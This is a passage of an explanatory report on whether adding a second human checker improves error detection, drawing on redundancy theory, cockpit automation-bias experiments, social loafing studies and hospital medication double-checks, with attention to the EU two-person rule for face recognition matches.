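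Sagan and Bunn assume a loss of effort, while Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives one from incentives. In Cheng's model, team members watch for errors independently, watching carefully takes effort, and everyone receives the same punishment if an error gets past the whole team. A new member makes such a failure less likely, so everyone else has less reason to work hard. Cheng proves that each person's miss rate rises as the team grows.

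Whether the team does better or worse than a lone checker depends on how quickly the effort needed for extra care rises. Suppose each minute of checking halves the chance that a checker has still missed the error. If a lone checker would look for four minutes, two checkers in Cheng's model look for two minutes each, and the pair misses as many errors as the lone checker would. The employer pays two people but gets only as much checking as one would do alone. If the lone checker misses 10 percent of errors, this is the break-even case described earlier, in which each person's detection rate falls to 68 percent.

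Two people do better than one when the last improvements are the hardest, as they usually are. Suppose each halving of the miss rate takes twice as long as the one before. A checker who misses 10 percent of errors alone then misses about 22 percent in a pair, and the pair together misses 4.6 percent. That is less than half the lone checker's rate, but well above the 1 percent expected if the two checked independently and worked as hard as they would alone. A second checker raises the miss rate only if each halving takes less time than the one before. This might happen if most of the work lay in finding the files and enlarging the photographs, and closer inspection was easy after that. Each of the two might then stop before finishing that preparation.

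The model leaves out pride, habit and any penalty for an individual's own misses. If a supervisor under the two-person rule checks each officer's answers separately, an officer can't rely on a careful colleague to hide a careless confirmation. But Cheng's incentive to do less remains if only the joint result has consequences.

### When the extra person is the problem

Sagan's two other warnings do not depend on anyone making less effort. One is about common-mode errors, which are single faults that disable every component at once. In an extract quoted by Farnam Street, he imagines a jet on which 40 percent of engine failures, such as fires, destroy all the other engines too. If we assume for simplicity that each engine fails on 1 flight in 10, a jet loses all power on 10 percent of flights with one engine, 8.2 percent with two and 11.5 percent with three. The third engine raises the risk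 because the chance that it destroys the others outweighs its benefit as a backup.

A larger guard force is more likely to include someone who secretly works for the attackers. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates a security force with this risk and with shirking. In the simulation, the risk of infiltrators could make security fall as the force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the damage from infiltrators worse. The simulation contains no observations of real guards, so it can show only what follows from Sagan's ideas.

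When two people must both confirm a match, a bribed or malicious officer can block a true match but can't approve a false one without the other's agreement. Bunn points out that a larger guard force has enough people for a two-man rule, under which nobody is ever alone in a position to cause a catastrophe. People who handle nuclear weapons routinely follow such a rule, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards work in threes. The formulas for honest mistakes leave out this protection against deliberate misuse. Even among honest checkers, though, adding a second person can cause an error if a confident colleague talks the other out of a correct doubt.

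Finally, Sagan warns that people who feel safer take more risks. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, managers at the rocket's manufacturer dropped their objection to launching in the cold after an official reminded them that a second rubber seal backed up the first. The cold disabled both seals. Sagan interprets the managers' decision as overcompensation for a safety measure, though he acknowledges that others blame production pressure or a gradual acceptance of danger. Police using face recognition might similarly search with worse photographs because they know two people will look at the results.

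Redundancy can also hide declining performance. Bakx cites Sagan's earlier argument that failures are less visible in a system with backups, because the backups make up for them. If a second checker quietly corrects a colleague's mistakes every week, others may not notice that the colleague needs more training or a rest.

### What two confirmations cost

Dual-circuit brakes work as long as either circuit does. Under the EU rule, however, both checkers must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A second checker can therefore stop a false match that the first confirmed, but can also wrongly reject a true one.

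Suppose the software proposes 1,000 matches, of which 800 are true and 200 false. Each checker wrongly confirms 20 percent of the false matches and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the true ones. A lone checker passes 40 false matches and rejects 80 true ones.

Two independent checkers both confirm a false match with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they confirm 8 false matches. They both confirm a true match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so they confirm 648 true matches and reject 152. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.5 for both false and true matches, the probabilities rise to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12 for a false match and 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.855 for a true one.

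| | False matches passed | True matches rejected | False share of confirmed matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 40 | 80 | 5.3% |
| Two checkers, r = 0 | 8 | 152 | 1.2% |
| Two checkers, r = 0.5 | 24 | 116 | 3.4% |

Of the matches the first checker accepts, the independent second checker rejects 32 false ones and 72 true ones. So when the second checker overrules a "yes", the first checker was right more than two-thirds of the time. The second checker is much more likely to reject any given false match than any given true one, but true matches are so much more common that they make up most of the rejections.

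Correlation reduces the number of matches the second checker rejects, but not the ratio of true to false matches among them. At r = 0.5, the second checker rejects 16 false matches and 36 true ones, which is still 2.25 true matches for each false one. A police force should accept that ratio if it considers a wrongful arrest much worse than two or three missed identifications, since other evidence may still lead to a suspect whose match the checkers rejected. The second check also adds 760 comparisons per 1,000 candidates if the second person looks only at matches that the first has confirmed.

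The trade-off between stopping false matches and losing true ones depends heavily on how often the software is wrong. If 500 of the 1,000 candidates are false, an independent second checker stops 80 false matches and loses 45 true ones. If only 20 are false, the second checker stops about 3 false matches and loses 88 true ones. A second confirmation is therefore most valuable for searches that produce many wrong candidates, such as those with poor photographs or no similarity threshold. But checkers also have the least information on these searches, and their errors may be more strongly correlated.

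Both effects can disappear if the checkers become less careful. Suppose both start to trust the software and confirm matches more readily, so that each now passes 45 percent of false matches and rejects only 5 percent of true ones. If their errors are independent, the pair passes about 40 false matches and rejects 78 true ones, almost the same result as one careful person working alone.

Overcompensation could cancel the benefit of a second checker even if both checkers stay careful. At r = 0.5, the pair passes 12 percent of false matches. If officers begin to search with worse images and the number of false candidates rises from 200 to 333, the pair passes 40, as many as one checker passed out of the original 200.

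## Do two-person cockpit crews catch automation errors better?

Airline cockpits are a good place to measure what a second checker adds, because two pilots work with automation that is nearly always right. NASA funded experiments on whether a second person protects a crew from automation bias, and later funded observations during real flights.

### An assistant that is usually right

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, first tests whether an automated aid causes errors. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft lined up with a moving target, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another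 six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate and the aid was not.

Students still did better with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who flew without it. The difficulty was to keep this benefit while catching the aid's mistakes. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds, so responsibility can apparently spread to a machine even when a person works alone. Those who thought that the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors. These are only correlations, and students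 who made many errors may have blamed the aid afterwards.

### Adding a co-pilot

For the crew experiment, Skitka's team recruited 144 students, of whom 96 flew in pairs and 48 flew alone. They flew four flights with the same kind of aid, which again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student was randomly chosen as the pilot, who steered and pressed all the buttons. The experimenters told both students to watch the instruments, but also gave the co-pilot 75 multiplication problems to stand in for a real co-pilot's radio and navigation work.

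On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and solo students on either measure, but the report doesn't give separate averages for the two groups. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the published version, describes teams and solo performers as "equally likely" to make both kinds of error.

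That is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. Scores varied widely from crew to crew, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 for missed events and 1.9 for wrong instructions. With that much variation and 48 crews of each kind, the experiment had roughly a 75% chance of detecting a true difference of one error out of six, and only about a 25% chance of detecting a difference of half an error.

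The result does count against a large benefit. Suppose that solo students missed a share m of the unannounced events and that pairs, as two independent checkers would, missed m². There were as many pairs as solo students, so the overall average gives

6 × (m + m²) / 2 = 1.85, so m ≈ 0.43.

Solo students would then have missed about 2.6 of the six events, and pairs about 1.1. The same calculation for the wrong instructions gives 3.9 and 2.6. The experiment would almost certainly have detected gaps that large, so the second student evidently added much less than an independent checker would. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

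The co-pilots also had little time to help. In this simulation, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody reacted, so a co-pilot had only that long to look up from a sum, notice the gauge and get the pilot to press the button. A wrong instruction could leave even less time, because the pilot might obey it at once.

Still, the pilot in a pair had the same flying tasks as a student alone. If the pilots watched the instruments as carefully as solo students did, every error that a co-pilot caught should have improved the pair's score. Either the co-pilots caught very few errors, or the pilots relied on them and watched less. The report has no record of where either student was looking, so social loafing could explain the result, but the co-pilots may also have been too busy with arithmetic to catch many errors.

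### Telling people to verify

Skitka's team also varied the instructions. The team told some crews that they could verify the aid's messages and others that they must. A third group was told that they must verify and was given an explanation of automation bias and how to avoid it. The aid's messages also included the word "Verify" for half of all the crews.

The prompt made no difference. Crews given the explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for crews only told to verify and 3.84 for crews with normal training. None of the training significantly reduced missed events.

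The benefit of the explanation is less certain than reported. The reported F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them, is 12.8. Recalculating it from the group averages and standard deviations gives only about 3.8, assuming groups of equal size, which is slightly above the usual threshold for significance. Crews who understood the bias also still obeyed more than two in five wrong instructions. The AI Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias may therefore slightly reduce commission errors, but this experiment provides no evidence that it reduces omissions.

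Three further studies in the report help explain why people follow an aid they know is fallible. Participants read about conflicts between a computer and ordinary gauges in an aircraft, a car and a nuclear plant, learned how reliable each source was, and chose which to follow. They showed no general preference for the computer, though in the car and the nuclear plant they often favoured whichever source indicated that they should act. Skitka infers that the students in the simulator had mostly failed to look at the gauges, rather than seeing them and trusting the aid anyway.

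If so, a second person helps only by actually looking. Choosing between two sources on paper is easy, but a busy pilot has to stop watching something else to check a gauge. Telling the pilot to verify doesn't change that, and neither does adding a second person who is busy with other tasks.

### Professional crews

*Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier, 2001) describes a simulated-cockpit experiment in which professional crews, like students, showed automation bias. Neither training about the bias nor prompts to verify had any effect, so the only measure that had seemed to help students did not help professionals. The best predictors of a crew's performance were how it did on a control flight and how important the event was.

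According to Skitka, the study that NASA ran alongside the student experiment used only two-person crews and had no control group of pilots flying alone. The paper's summary compares these crews with "solo performers", who were therefore probably pilots from earlier experiments. Such a comparison shows that professional crews still make these errors, but it can't show what effect the second pilot had, because the pilots and the flights may have differed in other ways.

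One result suggests that crew members can also share a false memory. In an earlier experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots tended to "remember" expected signs of a problem that had not been there. Mosier found the same in two-person crews after a false engine fire warning. When two people sincerely say they saw the confirming evidence, their statement is therefore weaker proof of a check than it seems. The same caution applies to two officers who later recall having compared a scar.

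### What one pilot catches from the other

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports observations from 60 flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the spare cockpit seat on these flights between 2005 and 2008 and noted every departure from the airline's written procedures, however small. One pilot flies while the other, called the monitoring pilot, watches the instruments and the colleague's actions. The captain and the first officer, who is second in command, take turns in these roles.

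Pilots made 899 recorded deviations, or 15 per flight. Only 161 of them, or 18 percent, were corrected. The other pilot made 63 percent of the corrections, so pilots corrected only about 11 percent of their colleagues' deviations.

This is far below the 90 percent detection rate in the earlier calculations, but it doesn't establish how often pilots miss serious errors. Many deviations were trivial, and pilots may have noticed some and let them pass. In the 31 flights for which Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences, 89 percent of deviations had no discernible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. They cite other research with higher detection rates of 36 percent in an audit of airline flights and 63 percent in a simulator.

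The rate also depended heavily on the kind of deviation:

| Deviation | Times observed | Times corrected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| Wrong configuration of aircraft systems | 62 | 32 | 52% |
| Misuse of the flight management computer | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Required callout late or omitted | 211 | 12 | 6% |
| Required verification omitted | 113 | 1 | 1% |

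Crews or others corrected 30 of 58 mistakes in operating the automation, but only one of 113 failures to verify a colleague's work. A mistake in operating the automation often leaves a visible sign, such as a wrong number on a display, while a skipped check leaves the instruments unchanged. On one flight, a first officer set a new altitude and announced it, but the captain was distracted by conversation and never checked the display. A skipped check can go unnoticed as long as the first person's work is right.

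Pilots also sometimes wait for an automatic alert before making their own callout. As an aircraft nears its assigned altitude, one pilot should call out "one thousand to go" before an automatic chime sounds. The call gives the crew a warning that doesn't depend on the automation. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed this call about a third of the time, often speaking only after the chime. If someone has programmed the wrong altitude, the chime may not sound, and a pilot who is waiting for it won't make the call.

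Rank also mattered. Monitoring captains caught 27.9 percent of the flying first officer's deviations, while monitoring first officers caught 12.1 percent of the flying captain's. Berman couldn't tell whether first officers noticed less or said less. In simulator studies that he and Dismukes cite, first officers tended to hint at an error where captains gave commands, and they were less likely to challenge an error if doing so would embarrass the captain. Pilots of either rank most often said they stayed silent because the error seemed too minor, and next most often because they hadn't noticed it.

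Dismukes and Berman acknowledge that, with a single observer, they could not test how reliable the counts were. There were also no single-pilot airliners for comparison, so the figures show how much two people miss but not how much more one person would miss. Electronic checklists that sense some switch positions have changed the task because they can remind crews what is still to do, but only one of the observed flights had such a checklist.

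### When every repeat of a check fails

Dismukes and Berman describe an accident in which two trained pilots repeatedly missed the same wrong setting. In August 2005 a Boeing 737 of Helios Airways left Cyprus for Prague with its cabin pressure control set to manual, apparently by maintenance staff. The pilots missed this in their preflight procedure and again on two checklists. As the aircraft climbed, they mistook the cabin pressure warning for a different alarm, and they passed out from lack of oxygen. The autopilot flew on for three hours until the engines stopped. All 121 people on board died.

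Each of these checks could have exposed the setting, but they were hardly independent. A switch that was set correctly on hundreds of flights looks correct at a glance, and Dismukes and Berman think that pilots can look straight at a wrong setting without noticing the error. Both pilots expect the setting to be correct, and each may also trust that the other has just checked it. In the earlier formula, the correlation between their misses is high even if neither pilot is lazy.

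Crews sometimes merge two checks into one. Many procedures require a pilot to set the switches in a fixed order and then read a checklist that covers the most important ones again. On 48 occasions, pilots skipped the first pass and set the switches while reading the checklist. This saves time, but pilots then check the listed switches only once and may not check the others at all.

### From a crew to two separate checkers

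A cockpit crew works differently from the two people in the AI Act. Pilots learn to work as a team through crew resource management, which airlines adopted after accidents that investigators blamed on the crew. Shively, Lachter and colleagues say one aim of this training is to make sure pilots draw on their teammates' opinions. Two people who "separately" verify a face match would, if that word is read strictly, form their opinions without hearing each other's.

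A first officer who doubts the captain must speak up in time, because otherwise the flight continues. Airline rules require a crew to abandon a landing approach if the aircraft isn't stable by a set height, yet on eight of Berman's 60 flights the crew landed after an unstable approach. Under the EU rule, nobody may act until the second checker confirms the match, so dissent should be easier than in a cockpit.

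Face checkers also usually have more time. They can study two still photographs for several minutes with no aircraft to fly, while the student co-pilots had seconds. A second checker of photographs may therefore do better than the simulator crews' failure suggests, unless the checker also faces a long queue of other cases, a workload equivalent to the 75 multiplication problems.

In another respect, the simulator task was easier, because the students' gauges were always accurate and anyone who looked at them could tell that the aid was wrong. A blurred still image can mislead even a careful checker, so the crew experiments are mainly evidence about people who don't look.

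Familiarity probably also affects cockpit crews and separate checkers differently. The eight crews on their first flight together averaged 22 deviations and the rest averaged 14, though the difference was only borderline significant. Pilots seem to coordinate better once they know each other. Separate checkers have little to coordinate, and knowing a colleague well may mainly teach them when they can get away with trusting that colleague's answer.

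Berman admired how a first officer entered a change in the flight computer and then paused before activating it so that the captain could check the screen. The two did this with every such entry for the rest of the flight. A face recognition system could enforce the same pause by hiding a candidate's name until both checkers have decided. The pause gave the captain time for a proper check, but not a blinded one, because the captain could see the first officer's entry.

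## Do people check less when someone else is checking too?

Skitka's student pilots may have watched the gauges less because a partner was watching too, but the experimenters had no record of where anyone looked. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin later logged every check people made on an automated system, alone or with a partner. They were testing whether social loafing, an old finding about groups, also occurs when people supervise machines.

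### Ropes and shouting

In the 1920s or earlier, Ringelmann had workers pull on a rope as hard as they could. One person alone pulled 63 kg on average, and eight people together pulled 248 kg, less than four times as much. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) describes this result and the objection that eight people may pull at different moments or in slightly different directions, and so lose force even if everyone tries as hard as they would alone.

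In 1974 Ingham and colleagues blindfolded people and made them believe that others were pulling a rope with them, when each person was pulling alone. With one imagined partner, people pulled at 90 percent of their solo strength. Poor coordination couldn't explain the loss because there was nobody to coordinate with.

Latane and colleagues used the same method with shouting. Thirty-six male students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of people shouting, so they couldn't hear themselves or each other. Each student shouted alone, in real groups, and in trials where he wrongly believed others were shouting with him. Students shouted 82 percent as intensely with one imagined partner as they did alone, and 74 percent as intensely with five. In real groups of six, the sound per person fell to 36 percent of the solo level. Latane and colleagues attribute roughly half of the total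 loss to poor coordination and half to reduced effort, which they named social loafing.

Most of the loafing therefore appeared with the first partner, and four more partners added little. The overall decline was much smaller than the one Sagan and Bunn assumed for guards. Even in Bunn's version, each person in a group of six would make only 44 percent of their solo effort.

Latane and colleagues note that the same students shouted both alone and in groups, so they may have saved their energy for the solo trials, when others could tell how loud they were. Shouting is also physical work, while checking is mostly mental. But Latane and colleagues cite an experiment by Petty and colleagues in which people judged poems and editorials, and felt they put in less mental effort as part of an anonymous group than when they alone were responsible.

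A more recent experiment, *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, used a task closer to office work. It estimated effort by counting each person's actions and weighting them by how long such actions usually take. People in the largest teams put in about 30 percent less effort than people who worked independently. Those teams had more than two members, so the figure doesn't apply directly to a pair of checkers.

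### When more effort changes little

Latane and colleagues suggest that some people hold back because they expect others to do so and don't want to do more than their share. They also point to incentives, since when n people split the credit equally, each gets only 1/n of what their own extra effort earns, or half in a pair. They predict that people would work equally hard in groups of any size if someone could measure and reward each person's contribution.

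A checker may have even less to gain. If a colleague catches 90 percent of errors and the two miss errors independently, the colleague would catch nine out of ten of the errors the checker finds anyway.

Karau and Williams (1993) proposed, alongside a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, that people work hard at a shared task only if they value the outcome and expect their effort to matter. Drawing on this work, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) write in *Lean back or lean in?* that people loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual contribution, when they see little value in the task, when a colleague performs well, and when their own work duplicates someone else's. A second checker duplicates the first one's work by definition, and in an office that hires well, each checker will usually have a colleague who performs well.

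The theory also allows for the opposite effect, called social compensation, in which people work harder in a group to make up for a weak partner. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* summarises earlier research in which people did not loaf when their partner was only moderately reliable, and a poor partner could increase their effort. This suggests that seeing a colleague's mistakes now and then may keep a checker alert.

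Working together can raise effort in other ways too. People often do simple, well-practised tasks better when others are present, and some compete when everyone can see who did what. So whether a second checker makes the first put in less effort has to be tested in experiments on checking itself.

### A simulated chemical plant

Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*) ran the first Berlin experiments. In both, people checked an automated system less often when they believed a crewmate was checking it too, and they were more likely to miss its failures. But people working alone scored so close to the maximum that a pair could hardly have done better, so the experiments couldn't show whether two people who each checked less were still better than one.

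Cymek and colleagues studied that question in 2016. Thirty-six people, all but one of them students, each spent 48 minutes running a simulated chemical plant on a computer. They had three jobs to do at once. They calculated how much of each chemical to order, with ten seconds for each calculation, and opened and closed valves in the correct sequence to replace the coolant in two vessels. They also monitored an automated system that controlled a set of reaction chambers.

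The system displayed one chamber at a time, with a diagnosis such as "temperature high" and the action it was about to take. To check a diagnosis fully, participants had to click on two readings, such as temperature and pressure, and compare them with the diagnosis. If a participant did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared and another soon appeared. Checking was therefore optional, and it took attention away from the sums and the valves.

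The experimenters told one group that they were working alone. They told the other group that the person at the next workstation was checking the same automation, that an error found by either would count for both, and that only the team's performance would be evaluated. The partner was another participant, but a partition separated the two, they were not allowed to talk, and neither was alerted when the other found something. Each person remained solely responsible for their own sums and valves.

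All 144 of the system's diagnoses were correct. The experimenters had described it as reliable but not perfect, and they kept it free of failures so that people would come to trust it, as they do with most real automation. The experiment therefore measured how often people checked, not how many errors they caught.

People who worked alone fully checked an average of 112.28 of the 144 diagnoses, while those who believed they had a partner fully checked 84.56, or 25 percent fewer. If believing they had a partner had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. The size of the effect is uncertain, as the reported averages and test statistic are compatible with a drop of about 2 to 53 checks.

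People working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, perhaps because practice made them faster, while those with a partner checked slightly less. Both groups had the same practice, so fatigue or boredom with the task can't easily explain the widening gap.

Some of the drop may have been sensible. People with a partner had help with only one of their three jobs, and they may have shifted their attention to the two they did alone. Cymek and colleagues recorded scores for the sums and the valves but don't report them, so it's unclear whether people put the saved effort into those jobs or just made less effort overall. A false diagnosis is as likely to be missed either way, but the remedy would be fewer other tasks in the first case and a reason to care in the second.

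### What the pairs covered

Cymek and colleagues then combined the two partners' records and counted a diagnosis as checked if at least one partner had checked it fully. Pairs checked 125.00 diagnoses on average, compared with 112.28 for one person. If pairs were no better than one person, a difference this large would arise about 18 times in 100 (p = .18). They conclude that social loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second person.

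The partners might have wasted their effort by checking the same diagnoses and skipping the same ones. Simple arithmetic gives no sign of this. Each partner checked 58.7 percent of diagnoses, so if both chose at random, the share that neither checked would be

(1 − 0.587)² ≈ 0.17,

and the pair would cover about 119 of the 144. The real pairs covered slightly more.

| | Diagnoses checked | Left unchecked |
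|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 32 |
| One member of a pair | 85 | 59 |
| Both members together | 125 | 19 |
| Calculated: two people checking at random at the pair members' rate | 119 | 25 |
| Calculated: two people checking at random at the lone workers' rate | 137 | 7 |

Loafing therefore seems to have eliminated about half of the gain that two people working at full effort would have achieved. On average, pairs still left 40 percent fewer diagnoses unchecked than one person did. By the earlier break-even calculation, a pair would have lost its whole advantage over a lone worker if each partner had dropped to about 76 checks.

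The finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't establish that a second person is useless. The reported figures are compatible with anything from pairs covering 6 fewer diagnoses than one person to pairs covering 31 more, which would be nearly everything that lone workers left unchecked. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the published test appears to count each pair's score twice, once for each member. If the groups were of equal size, there were only nine pairs. An experiment this small can detect slackening only if it is large.

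The pattern over time gives more support to the pessimistic conclusion. The pairs were clearly ahead only for about the first eight minutes. After that, the lone workers had improved enough to nearly eliminate the pairs' advantage, except in one later four-minute stretch. An office that tried a two-person check for a morning might therefore overestimate its benefit.

### Expecting a score of one's own

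If people check less because nobody can tell who did what, telling them that someone will look at their individual results should help. Manzey and colleagues tested this in 2013 with 46 people in three groups. One group worked alone, another shared the monitoring with a crewmate, and a third shared it but expected the experimenters to track each person's performance and report it back. People who shared the task without expecting feedback checked less than both other groups, so expecting feedback reduced the loafing effect.

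Cymek tested the remedy again in two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), this time with an automated system that did fail. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation made significantly fewer checks than people working alone and found 25 percent fewer failures. Even with the partners' results combined, these teams did no better than one person. People who expected individual feedback made about as many checks and found about as many failures as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person.

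How far a 25 percent drop cancels a partner's help depends on how good people are alone. Let d be the share of failures that a lone worker finds. Each partner then finds 0.75d, and if their misses are independent, the pair finds

1 − (1 − 0.75d)².

Two loafing partners would find the same share of failures as a lone worker only if the lone worker found about 89 percent. If lone workers find 60 percent, two loafing partners should still find about 70 percent. So if teams show no advantage, the likely explanations are that lone workers were already finding about nine failures in ten, that partners missed the same failures, or that the gain was too small for the experiments to detect.

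The feedback result is the most useful one for an employer, because expecting a score was enough to make participants work harder, even before they had received any feedback. It isn't clear whether they feared looking bad, wanted to beat their partner or were curious about how they would do.

Feedback can restore effort, but it does little to reduce correlated errors. In the simulation, the computer had a record of which diagnoses were false, while a police force may not learn for months whether a match was right. The force could more easily report how often each officer opened both photographs, as the Berlin software counted clicks. But another Berlin experiment suggests that people can open a picture without taking much of it in.

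### A robot as the first checker

In the 2023 experiment, Cymek and colleagues replaced the human partner with a robot. They analysed results from 42 of the 44 students they recruited. The students searched pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Each picture was blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of the board each student uncovered and for how long.

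One group worked alone. The other saw the same 320 pictures with red marks around the defects, and believed that an industrial robot arm named Panda had already inspected the boards. They had watched Panda move a camera over a tray of boards, and could hear it working behind a partition. The experimenters told them to find any defects that Panda had missed and to remove any wrong marks. Panda inspected nothing, and the experimenters had placed the marks themselves. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the experiment, but in the last quarter five of the 24 defects had no mark.

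Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.30, so the second group missed more than twice as many (1.70 versus 0.77). The evidence is moderate. The reported p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which can detect only a difference in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test gives about .07.

The two groups didn't differ significantly on any measure of effort. Both uncovered around 90 percent of each picture and spent about the same time on it, roughly 19 seconds at first and 11 towards the end. Both said they had put in a lot of effort, had done a very good job and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students who followed the robot kept moving the mouse as before but paid less attention to what it uncovered. They cite an earlier experiment in which people opened the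 information that exposed an automated assistant's error, but missed the error and afterwards couldn't say what the information had been.

If that is right, a supervisor could see two officers spend the same eleven seconds on a face match without knowing which had compared the noses. Asking them wouldn't settle it either. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people who filled gift bags with cotton balls alongside a robot tended to report less effort than those who worked without one, but they filled as many bags and made no more mistakes. The hint of loafing there was in what people reported, whereas the other experiment found it in what they missed.

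Feelings of responsibility are an equally uncertain guide to how much effort people make. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes a brainstorming experiment by Alnuaimi and colleagues with 140 people in 32 teams, in which diffusion of responsibility helped explain why members of larger teams loafed more. But the students who missed more defects when checking after the robot felt no less responsible than the others. In the chemical plant, people with a partner knew they were not solely responsible for the monitoring, yet they reported about as much motivation as those who worked alone.

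It's also debatable whether the robot result is social loafing. The students who followed Panda had searched 240 boards without finding an unmarked defect, while those working alone had been finding defects throughout. People may stop noticing something they never encounter, whether or not they think of the robot as a teammate. The marks may also have drawn the students' eyes away from the rest of the board. A third group, shown the same marks but told they came from an ordinary computer program, could have helped show whether the idea of a partner mattered. Without such a group, the result fits automation bias just as well, with the overlooked defects as omission errors.

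For anyone deciding whether to keep the human check, what the effect is called matters less than how many defects are missed. The marks covered 91 of the 96 defects. If the students left those marks in place and found 3.3 of the remaining five, the "robot" and the student together missed fewer than two. A student working alone missed about 19. The second check was worse than it could have been, but it still caught two-thirds of the defects the first had missed.

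### From students to police officers

Dietlind Helene Cymek, who led the robot experiment, considers the laboratory setting its main limitation. In an interview with Brewer Gillham (2023) in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, she called for tests in real workplaces with skilled people who routinely work alongside robots. Her colleague Linda Onnasch expects larger losses there, because shifts are longer than the 90-minute experiment and workers get little feedback. The slow decline among partners in the chemical plant is consistent with this, but 48 minutes is too short to show what happens over an eight-hour shift.

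Laboratory studies may also understate loafing because participants know they are being studied. But they may overstate it too, because nothing serious depended on the students' checks, and those in the chemical plant experiment received only 15 euros or course credit. According to Karau and Williams's theory, people loaf less when they value the outcome. An officer whose confirmation could put someone in jail has more reason to look closely, though that care may fade after the software has been right a few hundred times in a row.

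The partners in the chemical plant were strangers who never saw each other's results, so they had to guess how reliable their partner was. Colleagues in an office learn this quickly, and could loaf more if the colleague is excellent or less if the colleague is careless. Cymek and Manzey found that when people checked chemical products one after the other, those who followed a nearly faultless partner checked less as time went on.

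The experiments match the EU's two-person rule well in one respect, because an error found by either partner counted for the team, just as either checker can block a face match. But the AI Act requires the system to log both checkers' names, while the participants who loafed most expected nobody to look at their individual results. Officers whose names are logged know that someone could trace a bad match to them, but also that nobody is likely to look unless the case goes wrong. The Berlin experiments did not test this situation, which lies somewhere between anonymity and feedback.

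All of these monitoring experiments also come from one circle of researchers, since Manzey or Cymek took part in each. The chemical plant experiments used the same kind of simulated task. The drop in checking has appeared often enough in this work that chance is an unlikely explanation, but another laboratory with different software and a different kind of error could find a larger or smaller drop.

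Finally, people in the chemical plant could let a diagnosis pass without doing anything, and the researchers counted that as a missing check. A police officer under the two-person rule has to enter a decision on every match, but one who relies on a colleague can still open both photographs, glance at them and click "confirm". Officers would therefore probably slacken more like the students in the robot experiment, whose slackening didn't show in the time they took or in their own reports.

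## Has double-checking reduced medication errors?

Hospitals have required nurses to check each other's work for decades, so they have far more experience with second checkers than any laboratory. According to *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), American hospitals adopted the idea in the 1960s from engineers' use of backups, and nobody tested at the time whether it reduced errors. Because nurses usually check a colleague's preparation rather than a machine's output, hospital studies are better evidence about relying on a colleague than about automation bias.

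### From a calculation to a signature

Suppose a doctor orders 0.1 mg of morphine per kilogram for a child who weighs 20 kg. The nurse correctly works out a dose of 2 mg and takes a vial containing 10 mg per millilitre. She should draw up 0.2 ml, but she misplaces the decimal point and draws up 2 ml, ten times too much.

A nurse might draw up 2 ml of morphine for a 2 mg dose that needs only 0.2 ml. In a blinded check, which hospitals call an independent double check, a second nurse reads the order and calculates the volume without hearing the first nurse's answer. She gets 0.2 ml, looks at the syringe and sees the mistake. In a primed check, the first nurse holds up the syringe and says, "Two milligrams of morphine, two millilitres." The second nurse may then confirm only that the syringe contains 2 ml. Both nurses sign the chart either way, so the chart doesn't show which kind of check they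 did.

The dose calculation seems especially easy to skip. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which observers watched nurses give 2,000 doses in a British children's hospital. The nurses followed 11 of the 15 steps in the double-checking procedure at least 90 percent of the time, but double-checked the dose calculation only 30 percent of the time. In a simulation exercise, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. They checked the dosage most often, 48 percent of the time.

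Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. Of these trusts, 63 percent required the second check to be independent, but only 26 percent explained how to do an independent check or why independence matters. One medication safety officer told them that nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?" Only 4 percent of the 48 officers who responded thought checks in their trust always followed the policy. These officers don't do the checks, so they may be wrong about how often nurses depart from the policy.

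### What 298 nurses did in Sydney

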